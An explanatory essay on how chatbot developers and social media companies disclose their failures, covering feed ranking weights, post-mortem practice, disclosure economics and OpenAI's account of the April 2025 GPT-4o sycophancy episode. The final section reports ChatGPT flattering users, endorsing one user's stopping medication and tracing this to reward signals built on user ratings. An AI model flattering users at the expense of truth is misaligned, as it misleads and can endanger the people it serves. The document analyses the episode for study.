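# How chatbot developers and social media companies disclose their own failures: voluntary post-mortems, leaks and court records

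## Feeds, chatbots and the ways a company's mistakes become public

Social media feeds and chatbots run on statistical models, so their makers control their behavior only indirectly. Sometimes the results surprise the makers, such as when a feed fills with posts that make people angry or a chatbot tells users whatever they want to hear. The company can then explain the failure publicly or stay quiet until someone else reveals it.

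Since 2025, three chatbot developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), have published explanations of their chatbots' failures within days or weeks. Most of what Facebook and other social media companies knew about their feeds came out years late, through leaked documents, whistleblowers and lawsuits. This contrast may reflect a difference in honesty, but the two sets of evidence also reached the public through different people, and the systems that failed were different.

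### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, describes the one behind Facebook's feed. More than 2 billion people use the feed, and each has over a thousand posts waiting. A lightweight model cuts those to about 500, larger models score each one, and a last pass mixes the types of content so that the user does not get one video after another.

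Most of the personalisation happens in the scoring. For each post, models estimate how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of reaction $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the company gives to that reaction. Twitter published its version of this formula in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, found that it had the standard design most major platforms use to predict engagement, meaning measured activity such as likes, comments, shares, time spent and return visits.

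X, formerly Twitter, released a newer set of weights in August 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code with the help of an AI tool, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report to the moderators −234. In an invented example, post A has a predicted 20% chance of a like and 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. Post B has an 8% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.24. B ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. With equal weights, A would rank higher. A predicted 0.1% chance that the user will report B would lower its score by 0.234, almost to zero.

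A feed can fill up with quarrels even if nobody at the company prefers them, because quarrels draw replies and replies weigh a lot in the ranking. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports a 2026 study's complaint that replies count for much more than likes, though they make up under 7% of interactions on X. The blogger found a more mundane reason for this in the code's comments, which is that a rare reaction needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all. Both can be true. Internal documents matter so much in this history because an outsider who has only the weights cannot tell what the company expected them to do, or what it later saw them do.

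### What sets a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot's developer takes a model that has already learned from a very large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each score is a reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what these signals are meant to measure, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights shape how the chatbot behaves.

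Suppose a user shows a chatbot a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval; a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.50. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55, and training pushes the model toward flattery. (These numbers are invented; real training involves many more signals and answers.) The result is usually called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI suspected roughly this kind of shift in weighting when an update made ChatGPT fawn on its users in April 2025.

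Faults can arise in the system prompt and the serving software as well as in training. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message, for example to answer briefly and stay neutral about elections. Editing it changes the chatbot's behaviour without retraining. In the April episode, OpenAI's staff edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage, then started restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The serving software runs the model on many machines and turns its output, a list of probabilities for the next word, into text. If a bug makes this software skip the most probable word, users get strange answers even though the model itself has no fault.

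Chatbots and feeds are broadly similar in that each depends on a weighted sum that somebody chose, but their failures differ in timing. A bad chatbot update has a release date, and there is usually an earlier version to go back to. A feed's effects can build up as users react to the ranking and the models learn from their reactions. Narayanan wrote for the Knight Institute that understanding this loop takes extensive research and experiments. This difference may partly explain why chatbot post-mortems appear so quickly.

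Companies test changes to these products before and during release. An evaluation is a repeatable test of a model's ability or behaviour. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the changed version, and the company compares them with everyone else. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model and report how it feels, in what they informally call "vibe checks". These tests leave records, which often contain the first trace of a failure.

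### The post-mortem

A post-mortem is a written account, by the organisation responsible, of what failed, why, how people found out and what will change. The engineers who keep large websites running write them after outages. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's handbook for such engineers, tells teams to decide in advance which events require one: downtime beyond some threshold, any loss of data, an engineer having to roll back a release, or a failure of the monitoring. Deciding this beforehand makes it harder to skip embarrassing cases. But Google's engineers write post-mortems for each other and typically circulate them inside the company. Publication is a separate decision, which a company can make case by case with its lawyers and press office.

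A post-mortem usually includes a timeline, a cause, an explanation of why nobody caught the problem earlier, and a list of remedies. Google's teaching example, which Medrano Llama (2022) reproduced in conference slides, is a made-up outage. The discovery of a new Shakespeare sonnet sends so many people to a Shakespeare search engine that the heavy load, combined with a resource leak in the software, takes it down for 66 minutes and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries. The cause can be just a line of code, so outsiders usually learn the most from the explanation of why the tests missed the problem, which has to cover what the company was testing for and what it did with the warnings it had.

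Most such documents are also "blameless", meaning that they look for causes in systems and procedures and do not accuse anyone. The reason is that people who fear punishment hide problems, which then recur. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. A commenter under Tom's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* claims to have coined the phrase in a post on the engineering blog of Etsy, the online marketplace.

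Google says blameless post-mortems work well inside a company, but they are limited as public evidence. Such a post-mortem, in Google's words, "assumes that everyone involved in an incident had good intentions", so it cannot settle whether managers knowingly put growth ahead of users' welfare, which many readers want to know about a feed or a chatbot. After an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates and publishes the findings, rather than leaving the airline to report on itself. Chatbot developers have adopted aviation's practice of not assigning blame, but not its use of an outside investigator.

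The post-mortem has carried over to chatbots. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, said OpenAI's long account of the flattery episode reminded him of a good outage post-mortem, except that the incident was a "personality bug".

### Leaks, complaints and court records

A company's internal documents can become public even when it does not volunteer an account of its failures. In a leak, an insider passes documents to a journalist or other outsider without permission. In a whistleblower complaint, a current or former employee reports suspected lawbreaking to an authority, often with documents attached. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents and answer questions under oath. Much of that material stays confidential until an unsealing, when a court releases filings or exhibits to the public.

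| Channel | Who selects the documents | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|
| Post-mortem | The company | Staff; outsiders can only compare the account with what they saw of the product |
| Leak | The insider, then the journalists | The newsroom; the public, if the documents themselves come out |
| Whistleblower complaint | The employee, often with a lawyer, to fit a legal claim | The authority, if it has the power to demand more |
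| Discovery | The opposing lawyers, through their requests; the company's lawyers, in answering them | The opposing side and, in a dispute, the judge |
| Unsealing | The lawyers who filed the exhibits, then the judge | Anyone who reads the court file, often with passages blacked out |

Post-mortems, leaks and court records each give a slanted selection of a company's failures. Companies tend to write about failures they have already fixed. Leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers look for the most damaging memo and have little reason to include the reply that changed its author's mind. Discovery comes closest to a full search, because an opponent chooses the questions and there are penalties for hiding the answers. But it is slow and covers only what is relevant to the legal claims.

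After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he gave a few journalists access to the company's older internal messages, which they published as the "Twitter Files". Fortune (2023) called the result a selective account. The release was voluntary, but it was hardly a company admitting its own mistakes, because Musk chose the journalists, they chose which messages to publish, and the people under scrutiny were mostly the previous management.

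Checking is much easier when the documents themselves are available, not just someone's summary. In a discussion guide, Narayanan points students to internal Facebook papers such as "Is Ranking Good?" so that they can judge the employees' reasoning. Published software is of limited help. For privacy reasons, Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models and the user data, so nobody outside could find out why a given post had spread. X went further in 2026 and let outside specialists review its code before release, though Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it still held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

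### Four dates and two lags

To compare cases that came out in such different ways, one needs the same four dates for each:

- the start of the problem, when the faulty change or design went live;
- the first internal sign, when somebody at the company noticed this particular problem, in a test, a memo or a batch of complaints;
- the first public sign, such as a news report, a lawsuit or a wave of complaints from users;
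- the detailed account, the first public document that explains what happened and why.

OpenAI's first post on the flattery episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was a short apology rather than a detailed account. It admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and Willison called it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May 2025.

A hypothetical company changes its feed on 1 March, and on 10 March one of its analysts writes a memo saying that the change is spreading hoaxes. A newspaper reports the problem on 1 September, and the company publishes a thorough post-mortem on 5 September. The post-mortem comes four days after the newspaper report but 179 days after the memo. Until 1 September the company could have kept silent and nobody would have known; after that, it could only choose how fast and how fully to respond. The disclosure lag, counted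 from the internal sign, therefore measures candour, while the lag from the public sign measures speed under pressure.

The time between the start of the problem and the first internal sign is separate, and has more to do with competence. Engineers already track it, and Medrano Llama lists mean time to detection among the figures a collection of post-mortems can provide. If a company learns of a fault only from the newspapers, its two lags are equal, and a short lag is evidence that the company worked quickly but monitored its systems poorly.

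The date of the internal sign is also the hardest to establish. OpenAI released the flattering model on 24 and 25 April 2025, so by its own account eight days passed between the start of the rollout and the full explanation. But OpenAI also mentions testers who thought before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, and staff discussions of sycophancy that had gone on "for a while", and dates neither. The testers' remarks seem the better candidate because they were about this model's behaviour, whereas almost any large company's files could contain a general worry about a known risk. Whichever is used, the gap between the internal sign and the full explanation was at least eight days.

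This comparison is biased in favour of the chatbot developers. The date of the first internal sign comes from the company itself in a voluntary post-mortem, but in a lawsuit over a feed it comes from the earliest memo that opposing lawyers could find after months of looking. The post-mortem will therefore seem prompter than it was, by an amount that nobody can work out without the company's internal records.

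Several reasons could explain why chatbot developers have disclosed the causes of so many of their failures so soon, when social media companies mostly did not. One is that chatbot developers can trace a failure to its cause and reverse it, so they have something definite to report. Another is competition, since a user who loses trust in one chatbot can quickly switch to a rival, and a convincing explanation may keep that user from leaving. Companies may also be protecting their reputations, because they expect the story to come out anyway and would rather tell it themselves.

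## Why a company would publish its own failures

In 1981 two American economists showed that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet about a faulty product, because buyers can work out what the seller is hiding. The conditions are strict, and a company that does not meet them can often profit from hiding bad news. This partly explains why companies publish some of their failures and not others.

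### How silence gives a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. A buyer can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may print it on the box, print something vaguer, or print nothing, but may not lie. If the box has no label, the buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with any apples could have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Sellers therefore gain nothing by being vague, and they print the true number.

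Economists call this unravelling. If five firms sell products worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and none of them discloses its quality, buyers pay the average, 3, so the firms with products worth 4 and 5 gain by proving their quality. The remaining three products average 2, so the firm whose product is worth 3 gains by disclosing too. The last two average 1.5, so the firm whose product is worth 2 also discloses. Buyers then know that the one silent firm's product is worth 1.

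Grossman thought this fairly obvious where many sellers compete, since good sellers will want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. His more surprising result was that it also holds for a monopolist, even one that will never deal with the same customer again, as long as customers can refuse to buy. On Grossman's reasoning, a social network without serious rivals would also disclose its faults, provided that its users could leave and drew the right conclusion from its silence.

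Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a "persuasion game" between a buyer and a salesman on commission. The salesman can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about the product, but cannot falsify any. The buyer's best attitude is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever is missing is very unfavourable. Against such a buyer, the salesman does best to report everything.

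Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. Someone reading a post-mortem is in a similar position. If a company has fifty test results and describes five, a sensible reader assumes that the other forty-five are no better than the worst of those five, even if the company described all five accurately.

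The argument depends on assumptions about what buyers know and can check. In Grossman's model, sellers don't lie because buyers can check any statement after the sale at no cost, and buyers know that the seller knows the truth. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can even verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". People who use a chatbot or a feed can verify very little of what the company reports. They see only their own conversations or feed and cannot find out which internal tests the company ran.

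Grossman had a partial answer for facts that are too hard to check. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a car was built, but can tell when it breaks down. A seller can therefore offer a warranty against breakdown, and buyers will suspect any seller who offers less than a full one. Software companies rarely pay users when a chatbot fails, but a promise that a fault will not return works a little like a warranty, because outsiders can see whether the fault comes back even if they cannot check its stated cause. However, a company that breaks such a promise usually loses only some credibility, whereas Grossman's seller has to pay.

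### When telling the truth is expensive

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure has a cost. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting economist, worked out the consequences in 1983. Suppose each company's news has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For a company explaining a failure, 1 might be a harmless glitch that engineers fixed the same day, and 0 a serious harm that managers knew about for years. Outsiders cannot see the value unless the company proves it, which costs $c$.

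Suppose companies stay silent when their news is worth less than some threshold $t$. Outsiders then value a silent company at the average of the range from 0 to $t$, which is $t/2$. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so $t - c = t/2$, where $c$ is the cost of disclosure, and the threshold is $2c$. With a cost of 0.1, companies below 0.2 stay silent and outsiders value them at 0.1. A company whose news is worth 0.15 would be left with 0.05 after paying to prove it, so it accepts the valuation of 0.1. If the cost rises to 0.5 or more, practically no company discloses.

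In this case, outsiders know that the silent companies have poor news, and they judge those companies correctly on average. But they cannot tell which have mediocre news and which have terrible news.

Writing a post-mortem takes engineers' time, but the larger risks usually come from how other people use it. A rival may learn how the company trains its models, attackers may learn how to get around a safeguard, and lawyers may quote the document in court. These risks depend heavily on the type of fault. A bug in the software that serves a model takes a page to explain and causes little embarrassment. If the company published an honest account of how managers weighed growth against users' welfare, rivals would learn about its strategy and plaintiffs could use the account as evidence. Even a company with no particular wish to deceive would therefore publish many more post-mortems about bugs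 than about business decisions.

### When nobody can tell what the company knows

Costs cannot be the whole explanation, because managers also withhold facts that would cost little to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why they withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. One answer is that outsiders often do not know whether the managers have any information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Investors cannot tell whether silent managers have any news, so managers can hide bad news by saying nothing.

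The effect is easy to calculate for news spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability, in outsiders' eyes, that the company knows its own news. Disclosure now costs nothing, but a company that knows nothing has no way to prove its ignorance. Informed companies again stay silent below a threshold $t$. Two groups of companies are therefore silent:

- the uninformed, a fraction $1-p$ of all companies, whose news is worth $1/2$ on average;
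- the informed with news below the threshold, a fraction $pt$, whose news is worth $t/2$ on average.

Outsiders value a silent company at the average over both groups. A company exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking, which gets it $t$, and silence, so

$$t = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + pt\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + pt}$$

Multiplying out gives $pt^2 + 2(1-p)t - (1-p) = 0$, and the positive solution is

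$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-p} - (1-p)}{p}$$

| Probability that the company knows ($p$) | Threshold, which is also the value outsiders put on silence ($t$) | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

If outsiders think the company is as likely to know the news as not ($p = 0.5$), it can hide the worst 41% of possible news, and most silent companies really are ignorant. If $p$ is 0.9, it can hide only the worst 24%. As $p$ approaches 1, the share it can hide falls to zero, which is Grossman's result.

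When users post screenshots of a chatbot's strange answers, $p$ is close to 1, because the company has certainly seen them and nobody would believe a denial. It can still say for a while that it does not know the cause. That excuse becomes less believable as the weeks pass, so $p$ rises and silence hurts the company more. This may be partly why companies tend to explain visible faults within weeks.

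The situation is very different when a harm shows up only in internal data. Suppose a change to a feed makes a small fraction of teenagers feel worse. No single user could detect this, and the company would find it only by running a survey or comparing large groups. Outsiders do not know whether anyone ran the survey, so $p$ is low and the company's silence does not look suspicious. A leak of one such study damages the company by exposing the finding and by showing outsiders that the company does this sort of research, which makes its later silences more suspicious.

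A company can protect itself by not looking for problems in its products. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) describes an earlier model by Grubb in which a firm benefits from a reputation for rarely learning anything, because people then infer less from its silence. For a social media company, this would mean running fewer studies of harm, or studies that don't reach a firm conclusion. A short list of known problems could then mean that the product is safe or that the company spent little on research.

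A company could also commit in advance to publishing certain failures. In these models, it decides whether to publish after it learns the news, when the temptation to hide it is greatest. Google decides beforehand which incidents need a post-mortem, which removes that choice inside the company. If a company adopted a similar public rule, with a threshold outsiders could check, people could again take its silence to mean that nothing had crossed the threshold. Without such a rule, readers can't tell what went unreported, even after a long series of candid post-mortems.

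### Once part of the story is out

So far the companies that speak are those with comparatively good news. A company admits failure in a post-mortem, but this can still be comparatively good news if the truth is better than what people would otherwise assume. Jung and Kwon suggest that when investors learn bad news from elsewhere, managers who had been silent may come forward to show that the situation is less bad than people feared.

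The formula shows how this could work. Suppose the truth about a chatbot's fault is worth 0.2. With $p$ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.41, so the company stays silent. Then users post screenshots. Outsiders now know that the company knows, so $p$ rises to 0.9 and the threshold falls to 0.24. They also know that the news is bad, so they consider only values from 0 to 0.5, which halves the threshold to 0.12. The value of 0.2 is now above the threshold, so the company publishes, although it has not become more honest. Either change alone would have left it silent, but only just. The numbers are invented, and real outsiders do not calculate like this.

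Frenkel and colleagues built a fuller model of outside news, in which a report may be accurate or made up and investors cannot tell which. Their results reverse depending on whether the report comes before or after the managers decide. If the managers see the report first, worse news lowers the threshold for disclosure, as in the example. This effect disappears once a report is good enough, because investors doubt a glowing report that the company has not confirmed.

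If managers must decide before the outside report arrives, the prospect of that report makes them disclose less. A manager with middling results can hope that the report will be favorable. In the model, managers always hide very bad results and always disclose very good ones. They disclose those in between at random, with a probability that rises with the result. Frenkel and colleagues add that investors may still end up better informed, because they also have the outside report. The timing matters to users, though, because a company that publishes a thorough account after a scandal may have disclosed less beforehand because it could rely on others to report the problem.

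Other companies' disclosures can have a similar effect. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, describe how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to poor countries. When Chambers Development, a waste-disposal company, wrote off some of its costs, other waste companies followed. Investors plausibly learned from each announcement that such information existed, and began to suspect that banks and waste companies that said nothing were hiding something. Dye and Sridharan interpret these announcements as attempts to influence the financial markets, not customers. If several chatbot developers publish post-mortems in quick succession, they may likewise be addressing investors or regulators as much as users.

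### What people make of silence and confession

These models assume that people draw the correct inference from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game much like Grossman's apple example. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed the number. The first player earned more for a higher guess, and the second earned more for an accurate one. If both had followed the theory, only players who saw a 1 would have stayed silent.

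In the experiment, players showed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld and guessed too high, at least until they had repeatedly been shown the withheld numbers. The players who stayed silent mostly expected this, so hiding a low number was a sensible choice. If the public treated silence as a sign of average quality, any company in the uniform example with news below 0.5 could safely say nothing, even if everyone was sure that it knew the news.

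Feedback might explain why people would be more sceptical about chatbots than they once were about feeds. Users learn quickly that a chatbot has been giving wrong answers, whereas Facebook's users waited years to learn what the company had kept from them. But students guessing numbers for small payments are in a very different position from people choosing a social network, and the experiment shows only that naive trust in silence is possible and can last.

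Other experiments have looked at confession, which lawyers call "stealing thunder" when they reveal damaging facts about their own client before the other side does. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave mock jurors different versions of a trial. One version left out the damaging evidence, in another the opposing lawyer brought it up, and in another the client's own lawyer mentioned it first. The evidence did less harm when it came from the client's own lawyer, apparently because the side that confessed seemed more credible. In Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), readers rated a company in crisis as more credible when it broke the bad news itself, and they tended to consider the crisis less severe.

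These results suggest only that if a damaging fact is going to come out anyway, it is better to be the one who reveals it. They do not show that a company gains by revealing something that would otherwise have stayed secret. A company with a well-kept secret is more like the defendant whose mock jurors never heard the damaging evidence.

The way a company explains a failure also affects how people judge it. In *Mea Culpa* (2004), Lee, Peterson and Tiedens found that readers thought better of a company when it blamed bad results on internal causes it could control, such as a poor decision, rather than outside causes, such as a weak economy. They also examined the annual reports of 14 companies over 21 years. Companies that had blamed controllable internal causes for their troubles tended to have higher share prices a year later.

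The archival finding is only a correlation among a few companies, and well-run companies might both explain themselves frankly and recover faster. The experiment is more awkward for anyone interpreting a post-mortem, because a company with its systems under control would write "We made a mistake in our testing and have corrected it", and a public relations adviser would recommend the same statement to a company without that control.

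### What the threat of a lawsuit does

Legal liability can encourage or discourage disclosure. Skinner (1994) argued in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* that American companies warn investors of poor earnings partly to avoid being sued. Shareholders who sue usually claim that they bought at an inflated price while managers were concealing a problem, and an early warning shortens the period in which anyone could have bought at that price. In Skinner's sample, companies gave advance notice of about a quarter of their large negative earnings surprises, but of fewer than a tenth of other earnings announcements.

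It is less clear whether the warnings work. In the same year, Francis, Philbrick and Schipper found that early disclosure did not seem to protect companies from shareholder lawsuits. But companies that expect a lawsuit have the most reason to speak early, so warnings and lawsuits can occur together even if each warning lowers the risk. Field, Lowry and Shu (2005) tried to account for this and found some evidence that disclosure deters certain kinds of lawsuit.

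All of this concerns investors, who complain about the concealment itself. A user who says that a chatbot or a feed injured her is complaining mainly about the product, and a frank account of what the company's staff knew, and when, could be the most damaging document in her case. A company therefore has a legal incentive to disclose a failure if the law punishes hiding it, but to stay quiet if the law punishes the harm it caused. This suggests that companies will be more open about strange or wrong answers, which rarely injure anybody, than about deaths or addiction. Their lawyers would advise this regardless of how managers felt about candour.

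### What each explanation predicts

Distinguishing between control, competition and reputation as reasons for publishing requires evidence that would be likely under one explanation but unlikely under another.

If companies publish because they have good control of their systems, their accounts should name causes that outsiders can at least partly test, such as a dated change, a particular bug or an instruction in a system prompt, and their fixes should last. They should also sometimes report faults that nobody outside had noticed, because a company that monitors its product well will often find a problem before its users do. Good control makes such reports possible, but with $p$ low, a company that cared only about its valuation would fix a minor unnoticed fault and say nothing. Regular reports of unnoticed faults would therefore suggest that the company has a policy of openness as well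 as good monitoring.

If companies disclose failures because of competition, they would probably disclose more when users can see the failure and can easily leave. People can switch chatbots in minutes, but they cannot bring their friends with them to another social network. Chatbot developers would therefore probably explain unreliable answers and declining quality promptly, and say less about harm to people who are not customers. Competition also gives companies little reason to admit a fault that users enjoy, such as mild flattery from a chatbot, which might attract users.

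If companies publish their failures mainly to manage their reputations, we would expect them to write about faults that are already public or that they expect to become public soon. We would also expect them to describe each fault narrowly, as a single episode with a technical cause and a definite end, and to avoid connecting it to the company's aims or to earlier warnings. The account should be about as long as the scandal requires, and any documents that come out later should show that the company knew more than it published.

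| | Control | Competition | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults the company publishes | Those it has traced and fixed, including some that nobody had noticed | Those that users notice and might leave over | Those already public or about to be |
| Stated cause | Specific enough for outsiders to test | Whatever reassures users about quality | Narrow and technical, with a clear end |
| What would count against it | The fault returns, or the stated cause turns out to be wrong | The company is just as open where users cannot leave | The company volunteers an embarrassing fault that was likely to stay secret |

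The three explanations make the most similar predictions about the best-known type of case, a visible chatbot fault that engineers can trace and reverse. When ChatGPT began to flatter its users in April 2025, people noticed at once, they could switch to other chatbots, and OpenAI could restore the earlier model. All three explanations predict a fairly quick post-mortem in that situation, so the publication and speed of OpenAI's post-mortem give little reason to favour one explanation over the others.

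Reports of unnoticed faults are more informative, but how much they show about a company's openness depends on who else knew. A company that expects a leak, or knows that an outside researcher is about to publish, may confess early for the reasons found in the studies of stealing thunder. Disclosing a fault in the company's own test results, which no user could have seen and no journalist was asking about, is much better evidence of openness than disclosing one that a customer had already reported.

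Disclosing a harmless fault is also weaker evidence of candor than disclosing a damaging one. Companies can admit to small bugs with little risk and gain credibility for when something worse happens, so even a policy of reporting faults nobody else has noticed may partly serve their reputation. That motive would be harder to attribute to a company that published a finding that its product harmed people, that managers had known about it, and that the remedy would drive users away. Silence is harder to use as evidence, because a company with no such publications may have nothing to report, may not have looked, or may be hiding what it found, and usually only a leak or a court order can show which.

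## OpenAI's accounts of flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published detailed explanations of two odd behaviors in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. By that November, ChatGPT was also using the word "goblin" unusually often, which OpenAI explained publicly in April 2026. Readers can use the two accounts to compare how OpenAI writes about a fault that can hurt people with how it writes about a largely trivial one.

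### From release to explanation in eight days

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model in early 2025. OpenAI expected its April update to the model to be fairly subtle and did not announce it. Staff rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April and monitored early usage over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so they changed the system prompt and then restored the old model.

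Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at American federal agencies, collects some of the users' reports. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted they were a messenger from God.

In its short post of 29 April, OpenAI described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025) found the post's contents less notable than OpenAI's decision to publish them on its news site. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story, so OpenAI could not have kept the episode quiet by then.

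In the long post, published on 2 May, OpenAI described a more serious fault than flattery. The model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It also explained how it trains and tests updates, which the short post had barely covered.

### How a thumbs-up can turn into flattery

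OpenAI trains each update first by supervised fine-tuning, on good answers written by people or existing models, and then by reinforcement learning. For the April update, it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This is possible even if every separate test was sound. Suppose that a frank answer normally outscores a flattering one by 0.10, and that each of three changes cuts the lead by 0.04. Anyone who tests the changes one at a time sees the frank answer still ahead by 0.06. With all three in place the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training starts to push the model towards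 it. (The numbers are invented, and real changes need not simply add up.)

Training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is risky because users are rating answers to their own prompts. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thought that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Unlike a stranger rating the same answer, someone who asks about his own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is good.

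Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, also inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict whether users would give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, in which a person has marked the better one, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer. He thought the chatbot could too easily get high predicted ratings without giving better answers. In his experience, reinforcement learning with several rewards always raises the one that is easiest to raise.

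OpenAI called its diagnosis of the flattery an "early assessment". It did not report training the same update without the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. It said only that ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases.

The system prompt may have been another cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". In its long post, OpenAI mentioned the system prompt only as something it changed to limit the damage. If McLaughlin was right, the post left out the cause that OpenAI could most easily have shown, by printing the old and new prompts side by side.

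### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The April update generally looked good in offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of questions, and the small share of users who got it in the A/B test seemed to like it.

The A/B test results were less independent of the update's training than they appear, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update added a reward based on the same ratings. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will do well in a test that counts them, whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy, but it did not mention this overlap.

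The safety checks were also poorly suited to the problem. Those that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but a chatbot can flatter users who have no bad intent. OpenAI had tests for some other misbehaviour, such as made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for it.

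Some testers had found the model slightly off. They were worried mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good metrics despite the testers' unease, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

Outsiders disagreed about how bad the decision was. Willison considered it the biggest miss of the episode. Lambert was more sympathetic, estimating that such a release involves hundreds of signals. He also pointed out that AI researchers make their living by improving measurable scores, so they find it hard to stop a launch over a feeling. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that the testers should have a veto, and that nobody should launch a model that seems off until they know why. He was astonished that such warnings were not already grounds for blocking a launch.

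Lambert is persuasive about how the mistake happened, but Mowshowitz is more convincing about procedure, because OpenAI paid experienced people to find problems its tests missed and then overruled them on the basis of those tests.

### What OpenAI left out in 2025

Critics welcomed the long post. Mowshowitz called it far better than nothing. He quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who respected the company for admitting plainly that it had run no sycophancy evaluations. Lambert expected people to cite the post as one of the best summaries of how a leading developer decides on a release.

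OpenAI's account of the flattery contains almost no measurements. OpenAI did not say how much more sycophantic the model had become, how many people had used it, or how heavily thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings counted in training. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that outsiders could not tell from the account whether the problem was a deployment blunder or a "five alarm fire".

Georgetown Law published a list of unanswered questions on 30 July 2025. Among them were:

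- who had authorised the release, and through what process;
- how the update had scored on OpenAI's internal safety measures, and what score it needed;
- which internal documents had warned about sycophancy before 25 April;
- whether anyone had told the affected users that ChatGPT had been giving them answers with these faults.

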